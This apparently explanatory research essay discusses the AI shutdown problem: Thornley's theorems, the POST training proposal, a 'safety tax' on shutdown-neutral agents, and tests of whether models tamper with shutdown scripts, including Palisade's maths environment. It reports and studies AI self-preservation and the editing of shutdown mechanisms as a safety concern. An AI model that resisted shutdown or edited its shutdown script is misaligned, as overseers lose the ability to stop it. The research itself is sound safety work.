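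I think the reply answers most of the objection. In the speech example, the neutral agent accepts an expected score of 6.0 when it could have had 6.5. If the mayor's office wants the better speech, it can give the agent more time, and nothing is lost. But sometimes nobody is available to do this. An agent running an experiment overnight might find that its server will switch off at midnight, and that a small effort would keep it on. Its employers would want it to make the effort, but a neutral agent wouldn't. Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax", and argues that we should find out how likely agents are to resist shutdown, and why, before we decide to accept them.

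### What a shutdownable agent would refute

Benavoli and colleagues attribute to Thornley the claim that no useful agent can be shut down safely. A single agent could refute this claim if it did its work well and did not interfere with its shutdown, even though it knew how to and could do better work by interfering.

The trained language models go some way towards this. They can detect when a longer run would produce better work, at least in the sense that they paid for it more often before the training. But they only answer multiple-choice questions, and their answers have no consequences for them. The reinforcement-learning agents do act, but in grids where they can influence shutdown only by stepping on a square. The team plans to test the method on agents that use computers and carry out long tasks, which have many more ways to interfere with shutdown.

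Whether POST is easier to train than good values is also still unknown. If it isn't, it won't be much use as a failsafe for agents whose values have gone wrong. Thornley expects it to be easier because the rule is simple and because developers can observe how long a run lasts, so they can reward the right behaviour accurately. A ban on manipulating people is more complex, and developers can't reward compliance with it as accurately.

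Even an agent that fully satisfied POST would not refute the theorems. Such an agent violates Completeness, so the Second and Third Theorems don't apply to it. In the fact-finding example, it would lack a preference in all 36 pairs of short and long trajectories, whereas the Second Theorem allows at most six. The First Theorem doesn't assume Completeness, and the agent may well satisfy all of the theorem's six conditions. But that theorem predicts tampering only if the agent has a preference about the button, and this agent has none.

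Researchers could also start with models such as Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3, which by default did not interfere with shutdown in Palisade's maths environment. These models could presumably have edited the shutdown script, and several findings could explain why they didn't.

| If the model... | then... |
|---|---|
| doesn't realise that it can edit the script | the theorems don't apply to its situation |
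| has no preference between finishing and being shut down, even when we slightly improve one outcome | it violates Completeness |
| prefers to finish, but avoids tampering even when tampering makes no difference to the outcome | it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation |
| prefers to finish, but only when shutdown is not among its options | it violates Option Set Independence |
| leaves the script alone under its own name, but edits it when the prompt assigns another character | its preferences depend on the role |

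If researchers repeatedly failed to build a capable agent that doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing of its shutdown button, this would support Thornley's suspicion that useful agents can't easily violate the theorems' conditions. But these failures would be evidence about current training methods, and a better method could still succeed.
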